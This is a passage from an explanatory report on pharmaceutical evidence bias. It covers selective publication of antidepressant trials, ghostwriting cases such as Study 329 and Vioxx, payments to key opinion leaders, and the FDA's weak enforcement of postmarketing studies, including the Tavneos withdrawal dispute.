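Selective publication is easier to prove because the FDA's files hold a nearly complete record of trials, including unpublished ones. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues used the FDA's reviews to list 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and then searched the journals for each trial.

The FDA had judged about half of the trials positive, meaning the drug clearly beat a placebo on the main outcome the company had chosen in advance. Companies published all of these but one. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later counted 37 trials in the other half, of which only 4 were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgment. The remaining 33 were either unpublished or published as successes. *Adjustment for reporting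 bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* puts the total number of unpublished trials at 23. A doctor who read the 51 published trials would have seen a success in more than nine out of ten.

The drugs looked stronger because trials were missing from the journals. Researchers measure a drug's benefit by its effect size, which is the difference between the average scores on drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. The effect size was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the published benefit was about a third larger. If the standard deviation on a depression scale is 8 points, the journals showed a benefit of about 3.3 points and the full record showed 2.5. The gap in effect size ranged from 0.03 for one form of paroxetine to 0.22 for mirtazapine.

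These results do not mean that the drugs were useless. The typical trial had about 148 patients. If a drug's true effect size is 0.31, a trial that splits that many patients equally between drug and placebo will reach statistical significance only about half the time. A company could therefore sincerely believe that a failed trial was a fluke and leave it unpublished, but doctors would still get an exaggerated picture of the drug's benefit.

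In 2022 Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in FDA files | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 37 | 15 |
| Of these, reported accurately in journals | 4 (11%) | 7 (47%) |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
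| Effect size in FDA files | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Companies accurately published all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs. They published two other trials inaccurately and did not publish another six. Five of those six tested vilazodone, and another review called them "astonishingly unfavorable". Companies published only the drug's two successful trials. Its effect size was 0.28 in the journals, compared with 0.16 in the FDA's files.

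The other two trials tested desvenlafaxine, and the company published them only as a single combined analysis. Neither trial had shown a significant benefit by the method chosen in advance, which counted a dropout's last score as their final one. The article used a different statistical method for dropouts, and the combined result became significant. The abstract highlighted this result, but the article did not report that each trial had failed separately until the fifth page of the results. When Turner's team combined the two trials by the original method, the effect size was 0.10 and the interval included zero.

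The improvement is encouraging but rests on four drugs and depends on which doses are included. When the team counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the effect size was 0.33 in both the journals and the FDA's files. The inflation disappeared partly because this analysis left out doses that had failed.

### How much of the gap is publication

In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the economist Tamar Oostrom tried to separate the effects of publication from those of trial design by comparing trials of the same two drugs under different sponsors. The antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, Effexor's manufacturer, and in one of three trials with other funding. Oostrom extended the comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, and found that a drug looked 49% more effective when its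 manufacturer sponsored the trial.

Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs had similar lengths, doses and patients. Oostrom's best estimate is that these features explain only 4% of the gap. Selective publication appeared to explain much more. Adding the results she could obtain from 77 trials never published in a journal reduced the gap by 20%. If each of those trials represented three similar ones that remained hidden, the gap would shrink by about half, and under more extreme assumptions by about 90%.

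This seems to contradict Heres and colleagues, but both may be right. The range around Oostrom's 4% runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still account for almost half the gap. Three-quarters of her data come from antidepressants, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect on their own. Her method compares trials of the same two drugs, so it deliberately excludes any advantage a company gains by picking a weak rival drug. She found separately that sponsors did pick weaker rivals. Kush Dhody, who runs a contract research company, told Drug Discovery News that the result might not apply outside psychiatry and that many unpublished trials were still missing.

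### Trial registration and compulsory results

Registration counters selective publication by making a trial's existence public before its results are known. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but few sponsors used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its journals would reject unregistered trials. The rule covered trials starting from July 2005, and older trials had to register by that September. Registrations rose by 73% in five months.

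Registering a trial shows that it took place but not what it found, so a 2007 US law also required sponsors to post results on the website. The detailed rules require them to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

The gap in results between sponsored and unsponsored trials shrank after 2005, and Oostrom found it smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. The share of unsuccessful antidepressant trials that companies reported accurately rose from 11% to 47% over roughly the same period. Neither result shows that registration caused the improvement, because lawsuits and bad publicity had also made concealment riskier. Turner and colleagues think much of the change might have happened without the rules.

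Enforcement of the 2007 law has been weak. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of sponsors complied and that the government had never fined any of them. By 2022 the uncollected fines would have exceeded $5 billion. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, Oostrom could find results for only 23%. Turner and colleagues favor having journals accept or reject a trial based on its plan, before the results exist. More than 300 journals offer this, but few leading medical journals do.

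Companies often report trial results more reliably than universities do. A commentary co-written by Gordon Guyatt, a research methods specialist at McMaster University, describes a survey by Hughes and colleagues of trials in three major medical journals. Industry-funded trials were more likely than others to have posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Ben Goldacre's group at Oxford, which tracks overdue results on the American and European registers, has also found companies more reliable than universities. Companies have staff whose job is to meet regulators' deadlines, while at a university the task often falls to a researcher whose grant has run out.

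So a sponsor's failure to report is a poor measure of its bias. Suppose ten trials test a drug, and five find an effect size of 0.4 and five find 0.2, so the true average is 0.3. If a university neglects to publish half of them, regardless of their results, its published average will still be about 0.3. If a company publishes all five trials that found 0.4 and one that found 0.2, it has reported more of its trials, but its published average is 0.37. Oostrom's data fit this pattern, since good results made publication much more likely for sponsored drugs but only slightly more likely for the others. Neglect still wastes the effort of the patients who volunteered, and it leaves doctors with fewer trials to judge by. Both kinds of sponsor should therefore have to post their results, but the rule reduces bias mainly when it applies to companies.

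## Ghostwritten papers and paid medical experts

Rules on posting trial results do not cover ghostwriting, in which a hired writer or company employee writes a paper and academics sign it as its authors. Most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from lawsuits. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued the drugmaker Wyeth over breast cancer in women who had taken its hormone pill Prempro. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to release about 1,500 documents. Fugh-Berman, who had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (2010) to describe Wyeth's work with DesignWrite, a medical communications firm.

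### From the publication plan to the sales visit

Hormone therapy relieves hot flashes, but Wyeth also wanted doctors to believe that it prevented heart disease and dementia. American law forbids companies to promote drugs for uses the FDA has not approved. But it does not treat journal articles as promotion, so articles could carry messages that advertisements could not. DesignWrite's 1997 publication plan listed the messages and the articles that would deliver them. Where no trial supported a message, the firm proposed review articles, which summarize earlier research and need no new data. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly planning meetings, and in 2002 managers asked for more positive publications and at least one study a month.

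DesignWrite charged Wyeth $25,000 for each of four reports on trials of low-dose Prempro and at first $20,000 for a review article. It sent the first draft to Wyeth, worked in the company's comments and only then sent the paper to the academic who would be listed as its author. Planners at one meeting chose a doctor as the possible author of a paper questioning whether progestin, one of Prempro's two hormones, causes breast cancer. The writer's instructions already included arguments that it does not. The article appeared in 2003, a year after the Women's Health Initiative, a large publicly funded trial, had found that the two hormones together raised the risk of breast cancer.

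Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth paid the academics for signing. They did gain publications, which universities largely base promotions on, as McHenry (2010) notes in *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. Some did real work on the papers. One psychologist complained of factual errors in the outline and agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her many changes. Another academic tried to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author and failed. In general, authors could revise a paper as long as they kept its marketing message.

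DesignWrite also helped submit the papers and answered the journals' reviewers. When one reviewer objected to a sentence denying a definite causal link between estrogen and breast cancer, the firm replied that the sentence was well documented.

The last step was to get the articles to doctors. In 2001 Wyeth paid $413,141 for a meeting of experts, a journal supplement based on the meeting, and accreditation that let doctors earn training credits by reading the supplement. DesignWrite assigned the speakers their topics and turned their slides into articles. The publisher mailed the supplement to 128,000 physicians, and Wyeth bought another 1,500 copies for its sales force. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite.

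These documents show what Wyeth intended and what the journals printed, but they cannot show how many women took hormones because of the articles, since doctors also got information from sales representatives, colleagues and earlier research that seemed to show a benefit.

### Merck's papers on rofecoxib

Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In a 2008 *JAMA* paper, Joseph Ross and three colleagues examined about 250 relevant documents from lawsuits over the drug. They found that Merck's own scientists usually wrote the trial reports, sometimes with a publishing company's help, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. One draft listed "External author?" first. Marketing staff planned the review articles, hired firms to write them and offered academics a fee to sign them,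 often as the sole author.

Ross and his colleagues also checked 96 published articles on the drug. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of the 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Doctors often rely on reviews to make sense of conflicting trials, and reviews give them less data to check than trial reports do.

Merck acknowledged hiring writers but disputed the claim that the academics had done little of the research. Only one of the study's researchers read all the documents, while the others checked a selection, and the team had worked as paid consultants for plaintiffs suing Merck. A critic in The Rheumatologist, a specialist magazine, searched the same database and confirmed examples of ghostwriting. For one listed author, however, the only document he found naming them was an unrelated grant request to another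 company that cited their work. The files are good evidence of how Merck produced papers, but the study's table does not prove that every academic listed in it signed someone else's work.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) on adolescents with depression. Study 329 assigned 275 of them to paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* published the report in July 2001 under 22 names, led by Martin Keller of Brown University. Keller and his co-authors concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

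The psychiatrist David Healy, a longtime critic, describes an internal company document acknowledging that neither Study 329 nor another trial showed that the drug worked in minors, and proposing to publish the "good bits" of Study 329. A hired firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information, drafted the paper, which thanked the firm's writer for "editorial assistance". The authors deny that anyone ghostwrote it. GSK's marketing staff sent the article to the sales force with a memo praising the drug's "remarkable" efficacy and safety in teenagers.

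In 2008, Jon Jureidini of the University of Adelaide and two colleagues worked out how a failed trial of paroxetine had been presented as a success. The protocol named two main outcomes and six secondary ones, and the drug did not clearly beat placebo on any of them. The investigators had tested at least 19 more, and the drug came out ahead on four. A useless drug tested on 27 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of favoring it by luck, has about a 50% chance of appearing to work on at least one. Measures of depression overlap, so the exact odds were different in this trial, but the published success depended on outcomes that the protocol had not named.

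New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, and the company settled. In 2012 it agreed to pay $3 billion over charges concerning several drugs, including unlawful promotion of Paxil for adolescents. The government alleged, among other things, that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article, which the journal left unchanged.

A group that included Jureidini and Healy published its own analysis in the *BMJ* in 2015. Scores on the main depression scale had fallen by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and chance could easily explain the differences. The group also obtained the original case report forms, on which doctors record what happens to each patient, for 34% of the participants. As *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* explains, the group used these to reclassify as suicidality some events that the company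 had labeled "mood lability". It concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety. Some of its members had worked for plaintiffs against GSK, and classifying harms takes judgment, but the finding on efficacy used the outcomes that the company had chosen.

The journal first attached a warning to the paper on September 30, 2025, three weeks after the attorney George Murgatroyd sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier. The notice mentioned unspecified concerns and a review in progress. By then the paper had 451 citations, some of them favorable, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). On March 24, 2026, a judge dismissed the suit because a journal article was not a consumer good under the law Murgatroyd had used, though he could file again with a revised argument, according to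 Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026). The journalist Maryanne Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that he has since brought a second case to make Elsevier warn customers before they buy the article. The journal had apparently announced no outcome of its review by August 2026.

### How common ghostwriting is

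Published estimates of ghostwriting run from 11% to 50% of studies, according to *Medical Ghost-Writing*, and some go higher. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials*, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) compared protocols with published papers for 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. They counted a ghost author whenever someone who had written the protocol, analyzed the data or written the manuscript was not named anywhere in the paper, including the acknowledgments. They found ghost authors in 33 of the 44 trials (75%).

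Joseph Wislar and colleagues at *JAMA* instead surveyed corresponding authors from 896 articles that six leading medical journals had published in 2008, and 630 replied. By their account, about 8% of the articles had a ghost author, down from 11.5% in a similar survey of articles from 1996. About 18% had an honorary author, who had not done enough to deserve the credit.

The two studies measured different things. Wislar's sample included editorials, reviews and research without company money. If one article in ten reported a company trial, and 75% of those had a ghost, the overall rate would be 7.5% even if no other article had one. Authors also have reason not to admit to a ghost, which would lower the survey's figure. The Danish definition raises that study's figure, because most of the ghosts the team identified were company statisticians. Leaving a statistician's name off a paper hides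 who analyzed the data, but it is much less serious than letting a marketing department choose the conclusion. Neither study shows how often marketing departments did that.

### How companies choose and pay key opinion leaders

Companies pay prominent doctors and scientists, known as key opinion leaders, to speak, advise or sign papers. They look for people who publish widely, lead trials, hold office in medical societies or help write treatment guidelines. For local talks they may prefer respected doctors who already prescribe the drug, and in the United States they can buy prescribing records to find them. They pay by the talk, day or advisory meeting, and often cover travel and meals. The company usually supplies the slides, partly because a paid speaker's claims must stay within the drug's approved uses.

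Companies have measured what they get in return. According to an internal Merck analysis described by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2005, doctors who joined a discussion group led by another doctor wrote about $718 more in Vioxx prescriptions over the following year than doctors who did not attend. The gain from a meeting with a sales representative was about $166.

Since 2013, US law has required drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, which the government publishes in a database called Open Payments. The database has also covered nurse practitioners and some other clinicians since 2021. Companies reported about $13 billion for 2024, most of it for research and roughly a quarter for speaking, consulting, royalties, travel, meals and similar items. Patients can look up a doctor by name and see each payment, the company that made it and usually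 the drug involved. The database does not show what the doctor said in a talk or whether the doctor wrote the papers published under their name. It also omits doctors practicing abroad and most scientists without a clinical license.

Researchers have linked these records to prescriptions. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) examined about 280,000 doctors who treated Medicare patients. Payments for the four drugs they studied were nearly all meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had received a single meal promoting the blood pressure drug nebivolol had 1.7 times the odds of prescribing it over its rivals, and the odds ratio for an antidepressant was 2.2. Aaron Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies of payments and prescribing. All 36 found at least some positive association, and 30 found only positive associations.

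Such associations could arise without any influence. If a representative brings lunch only to doctors who already like a drug, those doctors will prescribe more of it than their colleagues even if the lunch changes nothing. Some studies deal with this by following the same doctors over time, and the nine in Mitchell's review that looked at timing found that higher prescribing followed the payments. That makes influence likely, though a representative might also visit just as a doctor becomes interested in the drug. A rise in prescribing also doesn't show that patients did worse, since the promoted drug is sometimes the better one.

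The same difficulty affects published opinions. *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* (Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues, 2011) found signs that authors who received company money for speaking, consulting or research wrote more favorably about hormones. A company can get that result by changing an expert's mind or by funding one who already agrees. In the second case, every expert may be sincere, but the company's preferred views still reach more doctors.

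### Professional writers and disclosure

Companies and medical writers argue that hiring a professional writer is acceptable if the paper discloses it. Many doctors who run trials have little time or training for writing, and delay keeps results from patients. Professional medical writers took part in the debate published as *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* (Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues, 2009). Many journals at the time already allowed such writers if the paper acknowledged their role. Some evidence supports this defense. William Gattrell and colleagues (2016), several of whom worked for a communications firm, compared trial reports that acknowledged a professional writer with reports that did not. About 39% of the reports that acknowledged a writer fully reported at least half of the checklist items examined, compared with 21% of the others.

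The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors now sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the design or the data, drafted or critically revised the paper, approved the final version and accepted responsibility for the work. Contributors who don't meet all four belong in the acknowledgments. Authors should also disclose who paid for writing help, and journals collect forms listing each author's financial ties.

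These rules depend largely on honest authors and on editors who act. In a 2006 *JAMA* paper on stopping antidepressants during pregnancy, nine authors had ties to the drugs' manufacturers but only two disclosed them. *JAMA* later published a correction listing more than 60 ties. Demasi reported in *JAMA's landmark antidepressant study still doesn’t tell the whole story* that the online article still carried the old disclosures 20 years later. The journal replied that it had attached the correction to the end of the PDF.

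Accurate disclosure would not change who controls the data and the analysis. An academic can meet all four conditions by revising a company's draft without having seen the full data. Stern and Lemmens, in *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, are therefore less worried about a hired writer when academics control the data and the final analysis, and think an acknowledgment is enough in that case. The published report of Study 329 named its sponsor and its writer, but readers needed the protocol to find out that the drug had failed on the outcomes specified there, and the case report forms to recount the suicidal events. Healy recalls that his group spent years getting the data, months analyzing them and another year agreeing on a version that the *BMJ* would publish.

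## Drug safety studies after approval

Far more people take a drug after approval than took part in its trials, and some harms appear only then. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and the company gives it to 3,000 people in trials. There is about a 74% chance (0.9999^3,000) that neither the company nor the FDA would see a case in those trials. If a million people later take the drug, about 100 of them will have liver failure. The company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and one case would not prove that the drug was the cause.

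Many drug trials last only weeks or months, so they miss harms that take years to develop. Companies also often exclude people who are pregnant, frail or taking several other medicines, although doctors may later prescribe the drug to them.

### Reports, insurance records and required studies

The FDA learns about harms from drugs on sale in three ways. The oldest is voluntary reporting. Doctors and patients can tell the agency or the company about a suspected side effect, and the company must pass on what it hears, within 15 days if the harm is serious and not on the label. This works well for unusual injuries, such as the limb defects that doctors linked to thalidomide, but badly for common illnesses, because a doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack rarely suspects a painkiller. The FDA also can't calculate how common a side effect is from these reports, because nobody knows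 how many cases go unreported.

The second source is Sentinel, a system for searching the records of insurers and hospitals. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to build it and cover 100 million people by 2012. The FDA began with a pilot and launched the full system in 2016. Each insurer keeps its own records, with a copy in a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating center in Boston sends every insurer the same computer program. The program might find everyone who filled a first prescription for a certain drug and count how many went to the hospital with bleeding in the next three months. The insurers run the program and return the totals, so patients' records stay where they are.

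Sentinel can correct a false impression from voluntary reports. Dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010, drew so many reports of serious bleeding that it looked more dangerous than the older drug warfarin. FDA scientists used the Sentinel pilot to compare new users of each drug and found that bleeding in the gut or brain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as frequent on warfarin. Doctors had probably been reporting bleeds on the new drug and treating bleeds on the old one as routine. But the comparison did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of Medicare patients found more gut bleeding on dabigatran, though fewer strokes and less bleeding in the brain. Insurance records also leave out much about smoking and weight, and people change insurers, so harms that develop slowly are hard to track.

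The drug's manufacturer has no control over a Sentinel study. The FDA chooses the question and judges the answer, and insurers hold the data.

The third source is the company's own studies. Some are postmarketing requirements, which US law or regulation obliges the company to carry out after approval. Others are postmarketing commitments, which the company agrees to in writing without being legally required to. The FDA defines the question and judges the final report, but the company pays for the study and usually runs it. Under the 2007 law, the agency may require a safety study only if it finds that voluntary reports and Sentinel will not be enough, and it may require a clinical trial only if a less demanding study would not answer the question.

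### Rofecoxib and the 2007 law

Congress passed that law largely because of rofecoxib, the Merck painkiller sold as Vioxx and promoted partly through ghostwritten papers. The FDA approved it in 1999. Merck tested it against naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, hoping to show that it was gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Stomach problems were rarer on rofecoxib, but 0.4% of the patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

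Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, as aspirin does. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. The report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000 left out three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. The journal's editors published an expression of concern in 2005, and the academic authors replied that the heart attacks had happened after the cutoff date for counting them. FDA advisers discussed the heart risk in February 2001, but the agency had to negotiate the wording of the label with Merck, and the new warning did not appear until April 2002.

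Merck ran a trial to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, and found that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events. About 2,600 people took either rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. The events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after about 20 million Americans had taken it.

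Those rates also show why short trials had not settled the question. Over six weeks, 1,000 people taking a placebo would have about one event, at a rate of 0.78 per 100 people a year, and 1,000 people taking rofecoxib would have about two. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and colleagues at the health insurer Kaiser Permanente studied the insurer's patient records. They estimated that rofecoxib (Vioxx) had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies trial results to everyone who took the drug. In November 2004, Graham told a Senate committee that the FDA could not protect the country from another Vioxx. The agency's leaders disputed this.

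Before the 2007 law, the FDA could require studies after approval in only three situations, which it describes in *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*: accelerated approvals, postponed studies in children, and drugs, such as anthrax treatments, approved on animal evidence because human trials would be unethical. The law also let the agency require studies of any known or suspected serious risk and order label changes.

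It is unclear how much faster the FDA now acts. A study of 560 drugs found that the FDA Amendments Act had not changed the overall time from approval to the first safety action, though some kinds of action came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. The timing of warnings is an imperfect measure of how well the law works, since a required study can also show that a suspected risk is not real.

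### Accelerated approval and its confirmatory trials

Some required studies test whether the drug works. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because of an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

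Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced an approval of this kind in November for Rybrevant Faspro, a treatment for advanced head and neck cancer. Tumors shrank in 42% of patients, which does not show that the patients lived longer. The confirmatory trial is testing the drug in patients at an earlier stage of treatment. Companies often do this because patients who can already get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial that might give them something else.

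Such approvals are common for cancer drugs. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) counted 161 that rested on trials with no comparison group. The FDA attached 201 requirements to these approvals, 154 of which were meant to determine whether the drug worked.

Withdrawing a drug that fails its confirmatory trial can take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, and by 2019 the confirmatory trial had found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the company contested it, and the approval ended in April 2023. In December 2022, during the dispute, Congress shortened the withdrawal procedure and allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

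### What "on schedule" means

Companies must report each year on the studies they are required to do. The FDA assigns each study a status and summarizes the statuses in its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. The table gives the number of requirements in each status on September 30, 2024, the end of the fiscal year.

| Status | Meaning | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The company has not started, and the planned start date has not passed | 616 |
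| Ongoing | The study is on or ahead of its original schedule | 346 |
| Submitted | The company has sent in its final report | 185 |
| Delayed | The study is behind its original schedule | 485 |
| Terminated | The company stopped early and has not sent a final report | 4 |
| Fulfilled | The FDA has accepted that the company met the requirement | 156 during the year |
| Released | The FDA has dropped the requirement because the study is no longer feasible or useful, or the application has been withdrawn | 81 during the year |

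The FDA calls the first five statuses open and the last two closed. It counts pending, ongoing and submitted studies as on schedule. By that definition, 1,147 of 1,636 open requirements (70%) were on schedule, as were 80% of open commitments.

The FDA does not always have current information. Of the 750 annual reports that companies owed that year, they sent 583 on time and 66 at the wrong time, and never sent the other 101. When a report is missing, the FDA uses the latest information it has, so a study's status can be out of date. The label "delayed" can also be too harsh, because the FDA usually measures against the original schedule even when it has agreed that a company needs more time.

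Accounts published in 2026 seem to disagree about how well companies keep up with required postmarketing studies. The FDA reported that most studies are on schedule. Eglovitch (2026) went further in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, saying that most manufacturers had met their requirements. But 616 of the 1,147 on-schedule studies had not begun and could not yet be late. Excluding those, 489 of the remaining 1,020 requirements, or 48%, were off schedule.

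The second account is more favorable. A study published in *JAMA Network Open* in July found that companies had completed the required and promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs that had them at approval, according to *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The researchers counted drugs, whereas the FDA counts studies, and the results can be very different. If nine drugs have two required studies each and a tenth has 12, companies that finish all the studies except those for the tenth drug have finished the work for 90% of the drugs but only 60% of the studies. Including promised studies, or commitments, also raises the completion rate, because companies fulfill them more often than requirements. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 69% of the commitments set in fiscal 2018, compared with 35%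 of that year's requirements.

In September, *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reported that many studies of drugs and medical devices were behind schedule or overdue, based on an analysis by KFF Health News. The FDA's figures for drugs alone support this, with 485 delayed requirements. Delayed studies made up 30% of open requirements but only 16% of all those set since fiscal 2018, because the second group also includes finished studies and many that companies have only just agreed to.

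The fairest way to measure completion is to follow all the requirements set in one year. The FDA set 316 in fiscal 2018. About six years later, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were behind on 24%, and the FDA had released companies from 20%. The rest were on schedule or awaiting the agency's judgment. Older studies have had more time, and the FDA has closed 98% of those that were open when the 2007 law took effect, counting the ones it released. Among the drug center's studies in that group, companies fulfilled 1,119 of 1,553, or 72%, and the FDA released another 406.

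The findings of completed studies aren't always published in a journal. In 2019, RAPS reported on trials that companies had promised when the FDA approved their drugs. Of the 29 that should have led to a journal article, 14 had. The 2026 study found that the vast majority had published results, but it also counted results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov.

### Tavneos

Tavneos shows what can happen while a required study is late. The biotechnology company ChemoCentryx developed the drug for ANCA-associated vasculitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys. The usual treatment is steroids, which have serious side effects. Hilzenrath reports that FDA reviewers argued against approving Tavneos, partly because the company had supplied "limited safety data". The agency approved the drug in October 2021 and required a long study of safety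 risks, including liver damage.

By the fall of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. At its average rate since approval, enrolling the rest would take about another 50 years. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver injury that Tavneos had possibly or probably caused, and an agency official linked the drug to eight deaths (UA.News, *FDA proposes withdrawing Tavneos approval in the US*, summarizing an Ars Technica article). In Japan, 20 patients died after taking it, most of them from a condition that destroys the bile ducts (BioSpace, *Amgen deploys patients to defend troubled Tavneos in FDA hearing request*).

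In April 2026 the FDA published its reasons for proposing to withdraw Tavneos (Federal Register, 2026). It said that there was a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works and that the application contained untrue statements. The agency did not base its proposal on the liver injuries, but mentioned them as risks that no proven benefit now outweighed.

Both grounds concern the single trial on which the FDA based its approval, as it now wants to do for most new drugs. The trial assigned 331 patients to Tavneos or the steroid prednisone. In 2016 the FDA told ChemoCentryx that Tavneos would have to be better than prednisone at keeping patients in remission for a year. On November 5, 2019, the company's contractor closed the database and revealed who had taken which drug, according to the FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026). The results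 did not clearly show that Tavneos was better than prednisone.

ChemoCentryx staff who had seen that result then chose nine patients for a second review. Six had taken Tavneos, and reviewers reclassified five of them as being in sustained remission. The company closed the database again on November 20, repeated the analysis and got a statistically significant result. It sent the FDA only the second analysis. The five patients were about 3% of the Tavneos group. The published remission rates were 66% on Tavneos and 55% on prednisone, so without those five changes the gap would have been about 8 percentage points instead of 11.

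None of the three safety channels uncovered this. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for fraud, and an expert witness described the second analysis in a report filed in court in May 2025. The FDA then questioned Amgen, which had bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, and Amgen confirmed the main facts. In January 2026 the agency asked Amgen to withdraw the drug voluntarily, and 12 days later the company refused (BioSpace, *Amgen Will Not Heed FDA Request To Withdraw Rare Disease Drug Tavneos*).

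Amgen argues that the second review corrected a few errors and changed no clinical data. It accepts that ChemoCentryx did not tell the FDA, and says it would have acted differently. In July it asked for a hearing and submitted 71 studies of patients in ordinary care. It also paid the Duke Clinical Research Institute to judge the trial's outcomes again without knowing who had taken which drug. According to BioSpace, Duke found that Tavneos worked as well as prednisone but did not show that it was superior. Steroid use fell by an average of 81% in the Tavneos group and 56% in the other, which could matter a great deal to patients. But the FDA had not set equal effectiveness as the standard in 2016.

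The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial report in June 2026. According to *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol* (Kansteiner, 2026), the European Union formally withdrew its authorization in August. Britain has announced that it will do the same. In its *TAVNEOS (avacopan)* notice, Health Canada told doctors not to start new patients on the drug. Current patients can get it until May 22, 2027. In the United States, the withdrawal was still a proposal in the fall of 2026. The FDA must offer Amgen a hearing before it can end the approval, and the company could then go to court.

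### Penalties for late studies

A company that misses the schedule for a required safety study breaks the law unless it shows good cause. The FDA can then treat the drug as misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell. The agency can also seek fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million in one proceeding. If the company continues after a warning, the fines can reach a total of $10 million. The drug Tavneos brought in $459 million in 2025 (BioSpace, *Amgen continues to defend Tavneos as global regulatory pressure mounts*), so the largest fine would equal about eight days of its sales.

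Late studies in children carry weaker penalties. The FDA can treat the drug as misbranded, but it cannot legally fine the company or withdraw the approval for the delay alone. Studies in children made up 252 of the 489 requirements that were off schedule in 2024, so just over half were exempt from fines.

The FDA's 2024 report lists the agency's enforcement powers but not how often it uses them. The agency has relied mainly on letters and negotiation, and there is no well-known case of a fine for a late study. In 2017 an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* accused the FDA of doing too little to make companies finish these studies. The FDA disputed this (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*).

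Some delays are also beyond a company's control, since few patients may have a rare disease and some may not want to join a study of a drug they can already get. A company must finish its trials before it can sell a drug, but after approval it earns the same revenue whether or not it finishes a study, and the results might reveal a harm that reduces sales. The FDA could pressure companies to finish studies by stopping sales, but that would take the drug away from patients who may be benefiting from it.

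## Publicly funded trials comparing existing treatments

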